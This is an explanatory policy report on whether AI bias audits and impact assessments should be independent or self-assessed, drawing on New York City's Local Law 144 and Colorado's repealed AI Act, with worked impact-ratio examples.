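# Should AI bias audits and impact assessments be independent or self-assessed?

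## Bias audits, impact assessments and the dispute over who does them

Employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals use AI systems to score, rank or reject people, and some of those systems discriminate. Lawmakers have two main tools for detecting this. A *bias audit* tests whether a system's outputs differ by characteristics such as sex or race, and usually reports statistics. An *impact assessment* is an account of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, written before the system goes into use and updated afterwards.

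Laws differ on who may conduct bias audits and impact assessments. New York City requires an outside auditor for hiring tools. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let firms do their own assessments, but the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Such rules can apply to the *developer*, which builds a system and often licenses it to others, or to the *deployer*, which uses it to make or inform decisions about people. A *self-assessment* is a check by either of them on its own system, whether through a bias audit or an impact assessment.

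### What an audit counts and what an assessment records

The standard statistic of a bias audit is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool in this example just meets that threshold, but if it had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

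The rule is only a screen. The ratio is also 0.8 if the tool advances 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, a gap of one person that chance could easily explain. Legal challenges therefore generally call for tests of statistical significance as well, according to *Assessing AI* (2025), Miranda Bogen's survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit in Washington. Bogen also warns that a fixed cut-off such as 0.8 may not mean much and can give people false confidence in a result.

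An impact assessment covers more than a bias audit. Under AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, developers would have to describe a system's purpose and list its approved uses, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. For each use, they would also have to document the expected accuracy, whether the system intentionally treats groups differently, and whether its effects are reasonably likely to disadvantage a group. BSA, a trade association of business-software companies, says in *Enhancing AI Accountability* (2024) that assessments also make engineers examine how representative their training data is and how people labelled it.

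An impact assessment can expose a fault before there are any outcomes to count, such as a training set with hardly any older applicants. It can also describe good safeguards while selection rates diverge between groups, which a bias audit would detect. The two overlap, since an impact assessment may include an impact ratio.

Bogen observes that people often use the terms interchangeably, although "auditing" typically implies some independent analysis. The choice between an audit and an impact assessment need not determine who does the work, though this usage makes it seem to. A firm can calculate its own impact ratios, and AB 1018 would have made many deployers hire an outsider to carry out their impact assessments.

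### How far away the reviewer stands

The reviewer closest to the system is the team that runs it. A separate team in the same firm, such as compliance or internal audit, may have less at stake in the product's launch, but the same employer pays it. In a *commissioned audit*, the firm chooses and pays an outside reviewer. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments to employers, retained the auditing company ORCAA on these terms.

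Outside auditors are most independent when someone other than the audited company appoints or pays them. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over discriminatory housing ads let the company propose a reviewer for its ad-delivery system, but the department could object and ask the court to choose another. Academics and journalists who test a product without the maker's involvement have similar independence. So did the product-safety laboratory UL in its early decades, when, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, it answered to insurers who stood to lose their own money when buildings burned.

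Researchers often speak of first-, second- and third-party reviews instead. Bogen, citing work by the audit scholar Deborah Raji and colleagues, calls the line between second and third party ambiguous. Under some accounts of AI "assurance", the reviewer need only be "operationally distinct" from the system's developers, so an in-house department might qualify. Bogen prefers to ask about control, including who decides which systems are reviewed, which questions the reviewer may ask and whether the findings are made public. Another question is whether the reviewer hopes for more work from the same client.

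### The case for outsiders

The simplest argument for independent audits is that self-assessment creates a conflict of interest. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). The workshop dealt with general-purpose models such as chatbots, but a vendor of hiring software has the same conflict of interest. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from internal evaluations. Firms may also choose in advance the methods most likely to produce favorable results, and their lawyers may resist putting findings in writing in case an investigator later demands them.

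Outsiders have also found harms that the makers missed or did not report. Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025) gives two medical cases. Many hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and independent researchers found it biased against Black patients because it predicted who would cost the most rather than who would become sickest. Researchers who tested a widely used sepsis-prediction tool found it far less accurate than its seller had claimed and only slightly better than a coin flip.

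The Gender Shades study compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis products across combinations of gender and skin tone. Raji and Joy Buolamwini, describing their own influence, credit its approach with getting three major providers to reduce these gaps substantially. All three examples are research studies, so they are better evidence for letting outsiders examine AI systems than for any particular audit mandate.

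The public is also most likely to trust a finding that the firm had little chance to shape. Bogen adds that few people from the communities most exposed to harm work on in-house technical teams.

Audit scholars Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended in 2022 that the law require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. Civil rights groups largely agree. Gerchick and Akselrod, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), want auditors who are independent of whoever built or deployed the algorithm. McCormack and Schwarz of the ACLU's New York affiliate, the NYCLU, call independent audits critical but insufficient in *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, and would ban the use of tools that show a disparate impact on protected groups.

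In April 2025 a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and several unions backed AB 1018. EPIC's *AB 1018 Letter of Support* (2025) gave as one reason that an independent third party would verify the tests. Consumer Reports also signed the letter, but in its own position paper that August it asked for testing before release and periodically afterwards and did not specify an outside party.

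This case is weakest on auditors' access to the systems they review. Bogen concedes that reviewers with no formal tie to a firm can often test only the public version of a product, usually after release, when it may already have done harm. They may not notice when the firm changes the system. A system may also pass statistical tests for bias and still rely on stereotypes in ways that its outputs do not reveal. A commissioned auditor has internal access but may soften findings to win the next contract. Gerchick and Akselrod themselves warn that a firm can game a poorly designed audit and use it to legitimise a discriminatory tool, which critics call audit-washing.

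### What unions want besides audits

Unions see bias testing as covering only part of the problem. An impact ratio compares groups, so a monitoring system that penalised every worker equally for going to the bathroom would score 1, meaning no disparity. In testimony to a US House committee, Steffens described such systems as "algorithmic managers" that move decisions on hiring, scheduling, discipline and discharge from human supervisors to software that workers cannot meaningfully challenge.

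The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, wants employers to test AI systems before and during use. In its *Introduction* to AI in the workplace, it also calls for human review of automated decisions and for workers to be able to appeal decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing without fear of retaliation. It says employers should tell workers what data they collect about them and get their consent. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the federation asks for worker input from the research stage onwards and for protections that unions negotiate through collective bargaining.

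California has since enacted part of this programme in the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in autumn 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). The act forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate its output and must then notify the worker. These protections apply to each individual decision, so a worker can invoke them without showing any difference between groups.

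### The case for self-assessment

In 2023, the industry group BSA asked Congress to require impact assessments from developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, but it opposed compulsory third-party audits. It took this position in *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, which it filed with that US agency (the NTIA).

The filing relies on a paper that Workday, a maker of human-resources software, commissioned from the consultancy Access Partnership. According to the paper, impact assessments have three advantages: firms already know them from privacy law, they do not depend on technical standards that barely exist, and they can adapt as the technology changes. BSA introduced the paper as "a recent report on AI accountability". Workday is a BSA member, so neither document independently supports the other.

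BSA's best argument for self-assessment is that a company's employees may already have the technical expertise and product knowledge that an outside auditor would need time to acquire. They can also act while a design is still easy to change. Bogen largely agrees, noting that people with full access can trace why a system fails and experiment with remedies, and that even campaigners for strict accountability have wanted self-assessment before launch. But a company may find a fault and not fix it, a problem addressed by the research on companies that shelve bad results. A law can also give an outsider access. Meta's settlement, for example, specified what information the company had to give its reviewer.

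BSA also says that AI auditors have no standard to audit against. "In order to audit something, you need to have a standard," its policy chief Aaron Cooper told Ng (2024), in *BSA calls for Congress to follow globally interoperable standards when developing legislation*. Financial auditors work from accepted accounting principles, and a dedicated board registers, inspects and disciplines them. AI auditors had no such structure when BSA made the comparison in 2024. The NTIA's finding that "internal evaluations are more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations" supports BSA's position, but the agency still recommended third-party requirements for high-risk uses.

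An outsider can do a bias audit in the narrow sense by applying the formula for the impact ratio, which weakens the objection that independent audits must wait for a general AI standard. The lack of a standard is also not a reason to prefer self-assessment, because it lets the firm choose its own measure.

One case does help BSA. An outside monitor reviewed whether the lending company Upstart could use a model as accurate as its existing one but with less disparate impact. Bogen reports that the two sides reached an impasse over the correct method, particularly how to handle statistical uncertainty. So even a quantitative review can stall when nobody has settled the rules. Still, the monitor's report made the disagreement public, whereas an employee who lost the same argument inside the company would probably have left no record of it.

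The lack of standards also lets firms shop around for the auditor with the most favourable criteria, methods and scope, which makes the audits less reliable, as BSA told the NTIA. This is a serious problem for commissioned audits, but it is not an argument for self-assessment, because a firm that assesses itself sets its own criteria, methods and scope. It supports taking the choice of auditor away from the firm, or regulating the auditors. California moved towards regulating them in September 2026 with laws that include a state registry of AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

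Confidentiality is a stronger objection to independent audits, because an audit may require a firm to hand over trade secrets and large amounts of personal data to a company with weaker security than its own. Professional rules and contracts can reduce this risk. BSA itself points out that accountants must keep client information confidential. When academics audited the hiring vendor pymetrics, their contract let the company withhold proprietary information but not edit the findings.

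BSA goes further and wants impact assessments themselves to stay confidential. Firms would certify that they had done one, and regulators could ask for it during an investigation. BSA argues that people write less candidly for an audience. That is plausible, but job applicants and customers could not then tell a thorough assessment from a perfunctory one, and regulators would see it only if they had another reason to investigate.

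The last objection is cost. AB 1018 would have required an independent auditor for deployers whose decisions affected more than 5,999 people in three years. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the bill. In *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), it asked the legislature to remove the auditor requirement "in favor of self-assessments". It warned that "very few (and potentially only one)" companies could do the work, and that they could charge what they liked.

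For hiring tools, at least, there was more than one auditor. ORCAA had already audited HireVue, and *Going pro* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, lists another firm, BABL AI, that audits employment software. The institute, a British research body, describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc, so the worry about capacity has some basis. CalChamber made a better point about liability. The bill would have required businesses to use auditors who were held to no set standard of care, and made the businesses liable for the auditors' mistakes. The obvious remedy is to give auditors duties of their own, but CalChamber preferred to let businesses do the work themselves.

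### Using both

Policy institutes tend to reject the choice between independent review and self-assessment. Bogen argues that no single degree of independence can serve every purpose. Self-assessment works well for finding risks early and produces documents that others can check later. On its own, though, it is unlikely to give anyone lasting confidence that a firm meets outside expectations, which requires a more independent reviewer. Bogen wants internal and external reviewers to share their findings, so that outsiders can verify a firm's records and the firm can fix the problems they find.

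CDT has since become more specific about the risks of outside assessment. In September 2026, its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* accepted that outside review could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but stressed that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what their designers intend. A companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

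Combining self-assessment with an outside audit works only if the auditor can read the insiders' documents, but BSA wants to keep those from everyone except an investigating regulator. AB 1018 followed CDT's position on that question. Under the bill, the developer would evaluate its own system, and an independent auditor would then assess whether it had complied with the law. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan had tried twice before to pass a similar bill without the auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the addition of auditors "substantial but controversial". In September 2025, Bauer-Kahan's office announced that the bill would wait until the following year to allow more talks with stakeholders and the governor's office.

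## New York City's independent audits of hiring tools

New York City has required independent audits of hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, published two drafts of the rules before adopting a final version in April 2023.

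### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a prediction or classification, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. A computer must also have helped choose the inputs and their weights. Groves and colleagues (2024), who interviewed people working under the law for *Auditing Work*, point out that this definition excludes any formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person intended to discriminate.

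For the law to apply, the employer must also use the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. This means relying on the tool's output alone, giving that output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. For example, the law covers a tool if its score counts for 40% of the employer's decision and the interview and references count for 30% each. If the score instead counts for 30% and the interview for 40%, the law no longer covers the tool, even though the software is the same.

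The law covers every stage of hiring and promotion, so it applies to a tool that only screens résumés. But it protects only employees being considered for promotion and people who have applied for a specific job. Software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply is therefore exempt, according to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law also applies only to jobs linked to an office in the city.

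Each employer decides whether its tool meets the definition, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They base this on 16 interviews and public comments rather than a count of exempt companies, so it is informed opinion.

### The yearly audit

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. At a minimum, the auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

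When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median, and the impact ratio compares those shares. This can hide a disparity if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants. Men and women might be equally likely to score above the median, giving a ratio of 1, even if hardly any women reach the top tenth.

Auditors do not count as independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, they may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Employers and vendors choose and pay their own auditors, so these are commissioned audits.

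Auditors normally work from records of real applicants. A vendor may pool records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on an audit of the pooled records if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Pooling data from several employers can conceal a problem at one of them. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women at a large employer, but 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at a small one. The women's impact ratio is 0.6 at the small employer but 0.96 in the pooled data, and the small employer could lawfully publish the pooled figure.

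The law sets no pass mark. The department's guidance says that it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published those figures would meet its audit duty and could keep using the tool under Local Law 144. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

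### Publication, notice and fines

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. The employer does not have to send the summary to the department, and there is no central register.

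Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool on them. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must include what the tool assesses and how to request another selection process or a disability accommodation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the option to request another process as a right to "opt out", but the rules state that employers need not offer one.

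The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, according to the text of the law in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Local Law 144*. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but they note that the law does not make clear whether violations are counted separately for each system, applicant or job posting.

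### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search for the documents the law requires. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may have had no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may not have heard of the law, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Some may have emailed their notices or posted their audits somewhere hard to find, and others may have completed an audit but withheld it to limit their legal risk. An employer that keeps using a covered tool while withholding the audit is breaking the law, but outsiders can't distinguish it from one that hires without software.

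Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law because it cannot tell whether the law applies to that employer. Researchers can count the employers that comply openly, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance.

A later search had a similar result. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits and found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The gap may mean that some audits are missing, but this software does not necessarily score applicants, and not every large company hires in New York.

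Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier results. The rules don't require employers to keep earlier audits posted, so nobody can follow a tool's record over time without having saved copies.

### What the published audits show

Two studies of published audits appear to disagree about how often impact ratios fall below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues examined 386 entries for impact ratios, about a fifth of which had no value, mostly for Indigenous groups. Nine ratios were below 0.8, about 3% of those that had a value. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits of individual tools or uses, and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

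Most of the difference could come from the unit of counting. A full audit under the city's categories has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be

$$1 - 0.97^{23} \approx 0.50$$

This is only a rough check, because real ratios are not independent and Gerchick and colleagues had a larger, later sample. But it shows that half of all audits can contain a low ratio even when only a small share of all ratios are low.

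The 53% also does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. One of the department's sample audits covers more than 2,500 applicants, and its only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for a group of 17 Native American women. The tool selected seven of them. If it had selected eight, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. That avoids some false alarms, but the smallest groups may get no ratio. The auditor must still justify the omission and publish the group's selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

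The published figures may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. An employer with a poor result has a reason to withhold it, since a public record of disparity could help someone sue. Wright and colleagues note that a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, and suggest that the discretion the law gives employers may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8.

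### Applicants who drop out of the count

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. The rules require auditors to leave these applicants out of the calculations and report how many there were. The department does not let auditors infer an applicant's sex or race.

The effect can be large. In the earlier hiring example, a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Suppose it also assessed 30 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women.

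| The 30 applicants of unknown sex | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 40/100 = 0.40 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.80 |
| All women, none advanced | 40/130 = 0.31 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.62 |
| All women, all advanced | 70/130 = 0.54 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 1.08 |

The published ratio is 0.80, but the true figure could be anywhere between about 0.62 and 1.08. A figure above 1 means the tool favoured women. If the 30 could be any mix of men and women, the range widens to between 0.61 and 1.10.

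These are extreme cases, and the truth is probably nearer the middle. But readers cannot narrow the range, because employers have to publish only the number of applicants whose demographics are unknown, not how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule once missing data is taken into account.

If an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data, and asks only that the summary explain where the data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose test data came from random numbers. Such an audit can satisfy the formula without showing how the tool treats real applicants.

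### What auditors reported

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, in the law's first months. Auditors described clients that had paid for an audit and then withheld the results. An employer could lawfully withhold them if it stopped using the tool, or if it reduced the weight of the tool's score enough that the tool no longer met the law's definition. An employer that kept using the tool as before broke the law, and a job seeker would have had no way of knowing.

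Auditors also had great difficulty getting data. Most employers license their tools from vendors, and some vendors blocked access to the records needed for an audit. The law puts the whole duty on the employer, partly because many vendors are based outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer can therefore be liable for not having an audit even if its vendor withheld the records.

The interviews also revealed wide disagreement over who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some employers had another department do the "independent" audit. The final rules exclude such audits because an auditor may not have an employment relationship with the employer. But nobody checks an auditor's credentials in advance, so an in-house audit can pass as independent until the city investigates.

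The interviews show that some audits were missing for reasons Wright and colleagues had suggested, such as the deliberate withholding of results. They cannot show how common any of the practices described were, because several auditors who had published audits declined to take part, and those who agreed may have had more complaints than most.

### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

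*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One reason may be that complaints were misrouted. State auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells services to employers that need these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

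The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

Those 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. So the state's finding covers the employers that had complied most visibly, and it doesn't measure how many others used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

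Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, saying that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

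The department has become more assertive since then. Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. In autumn 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department investigated.

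Local Law 144 itself shows fewer signs of change. In August 2026 the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023, and offered the same guidance. That month Cunningham and Witt said enforcement could tighten if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. The City Council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

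### Two explanations for a weak record

Opponents of audit mandates can argue that the law costs employers money and reveals little, but very few employers have visibly borne that burden. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, warned that the law could significantly affect operational efficiency, often the main reason for adopting these tools. But an employer pays for an audit only if it accepts that the law covers its tool, and 18 of 391 employers published one.

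The claim that the audits reveal little is stronger. A job seeker can learn almost nothing about a particular employer from a ratio that rests on pooled records, missing applicants or random test data. But these faults come from the rules and the data, so they would spoil a self-assessment too. Connecticut drew on New York's law for an act it passed in 2026, but required notices without audits. Employers there avoid the cost of a weak audit, but applicants get no published figures.

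Advocates of mandates blame the law's narrow scope, scattered publication and poor enforcement. The Comptroller's findings support the criticism of enforcement, as do the researchers' long searches for that of publication. The argument about scope is plausible but unproven, because null compliance means we can't tell how many employers have exempted themselves. Only someone with the power to demand an employer's records could find out how it weighs a tool's score against an interview.

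Fixing all three would still not be enough. A register of every audit in the city would make the results easy to find, but it would not supply the missing demographic data or require an employer to act on a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the audits are inadequate as evaluations of bias. Their conclusion is more credible because some of them work for the ACLU, which supports independent audits.

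Neither side can show how the law has affected hiring discrimination. Wright and colleagues say researchers cannot know whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it, or only made it harder to monitor.

### A poor test of independence

The law also provides little evidence about whether outsiders audit better than insiders. Every employer with a covered tool must use an independent auditor, so there is no comparison group of self-assessed tools. Some of the published audits were not independent even by the city's definition, and the employer or vendor had commissioned the rest.

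The rules also leave an outside auditor little to contribute, because they prescribe the formula and the categories. An honest employee and an honest outsider with the same records would calculate the same impact ratios. Independence matters more when the auditor chooses which records to use, decides whether test data is acceptable, or publishes an unwelcome result. In New York, though, the employer or vendor controls the records, and the employer posts the results.

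In a fair test of whether independence matters, internal and outside auditors would examine the same tool with full access to the same records, and both sets of findings would be published regardless of the results. If the outside auditors found more disparities or chose more demanding methods, that would be evidence for independence. New York's employers publish at most one audit for each tool, so their audits don't allow this comparison.

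## Colorado's AI Act and other rules that rely on self-assessment

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, before deployers had to write any impact assessments. The state therefore provides no evidence on how well self-assessment works and can't supply the self-assessed systems that New York's record lacks. The act's text does show how lawmakers tried to make firms take self-assessment seriously.

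### What a Colorado deployer had to write

The act covered "high-risk" systems, which made or were a substantial factor in decisions about education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. This test was broader than New York's, because a hiring score could have fallen under Colorado's act even if the interview counted for more.

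The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) lists what each assessment had to contain:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce them
- the categories of data the system processed, and its outputs
- the categories of data the deployer used to customise it, if any
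- any metrics used to evaluate its performance, and its known limitations
- transparency measures, such as telling consumers about the system
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment

Deployers had to include only what they reasonably knew or could obtain. The act named no metric, so it did not require deployers to calculate an impact ratio. The attorney general could add detail through rules but never adopted any.

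An assessment was due when a deployer put a system into use, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of any deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Each year the deployer also had to check that the system was not causing discrimination.

The act assigned impact assessments to "a deployer, or a third party contracted by the deployer". It did not require the third party to be independent, so a deployer could have hired the vendor that sold it the system. Developers had to give deployers the information they needed for an assessment, as far as feasible. That would have eased a problem New York's auditors faced when vendors blocked access to records, though Colorado let developers withhold trade secrets.

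### Who could read the assessment, and what it earned

The attorney general could demand an assessment and the records behind it, and the deployer had 90 days to hand them over. These documents were exempt from the state's open-records law. This was close to what BSA had asked Congress for. Applicants would normally have seen only a general statement on the deployer's website about how it managed the risks.

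Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the assessment if they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. In return, they had to give consumers any comparable assessment that the developer had supplied. Oddly, this meant a small landlord's applicants might have had access to an assessment that a large landlord's applicants could not see.

The act's main incentive was legal protection. Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. In a lawsuit by the attorney general, the court would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it had met the act's specific requirements, including the assessment, a risk-management programme and notices to consumers. The attorney general could rebut this presumption. Suppose a lender found in its assessment that its model might underrate older applicants, and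 adjusted the model. If the adjustment later proved inadequate, the attorney general would still have had to show that the lender had not taken reasonable care.

A firm received the presumption for completing the process, whatever the assessment found. Firms therefore had a reason to assess their systems even if they were never inspected. They had less reason to search thoroughly for discrimination, because a deployer that discovered it had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. The act reduced this disincentive by providing that testing a system for bias did not itself count as discrimination, and by offering a defence to firms that found and fixed a violation through internal review while following a recognised risk framework.

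Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The presumption gave no protection against a rejected applicant who sued under other discrimination laws.

### The fight over the act

Much of the technology industry did not accept Colorado's version of mandatory impact assessments, although BSA had called for such assessments in 2023. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, wrote that companies were already building internal teams to detect bias, and urged the state to focus on strengthening consumer and civil rights law. A week after Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024, business groups wrote in a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), that the bill was "not ready for implementation". Polis had also called for changes before the act took effect.

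Consumer groups and unions defended the act. In December 2024, 13 organisations asked legislators to keep its main protections and strengthen transparency and enforcement, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024). The signatories included the Colorado AFL-CIO, a Teamsters local, EPIC and Consumer Reports. In slides for legislators, the Public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)* listed impact assessments among what its members liked. EPIC later favoured third-party checks in California, so its support in Colorado suggests that it preferred self-assessment to no assessment.

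In 2025 the argument was mostly about whether to delay the law. Consumer Reports circulated a handout that July accusing technology and venture capital groups of changing their demands during negotiations. Before a special session in August, TechFreedom (2025) published a letter from NetChoice and other groups asking for a "brief pause", while the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wanted to wait until at least 2027. TechEquity (2025) replied that companies "build better products" when they have to assess bias. Colorado never tested that prediction. The legislature could agree only to move the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

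Polis then formed a working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders, as The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. The group published a proposal in mid-March 2026, which legislators adopted almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

In April, xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the 2024 act, arguing that its discrimination provisions would force developers to change their models' outputs to match the state's preferred views. The National Law Review reports that the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, its first move against a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. The working group had published its proposal to drop the assessments before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not prompt it, though it may have led the legislature to act faster.

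The replacement, SB 26-189, reached the Senate on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14.

### What replaced the assessments

| | SB 24-205 (2024, never applied) | SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment and risk programme | Yes | No |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
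| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request |

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must still give deployers technical documentation, and both must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that fines can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must first give firms 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

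The new act helps individuals more than groups. A rejected borrower can find out that a system scored the application, correct a wrong income figure and ask a person to review the decision. But nobody has to check whether the system rejects Black borrowers more often than white ones, and a borrower could not discover that from an explanation of one decision. Firms still have a financial reason to check, since existing discrimination law applies and the act sets out how courts should divide the blame between developer and deployer.

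The Colorado Technology Association's chairwoman called the bill "more workable than 205", according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. Several other groups said it did too little.

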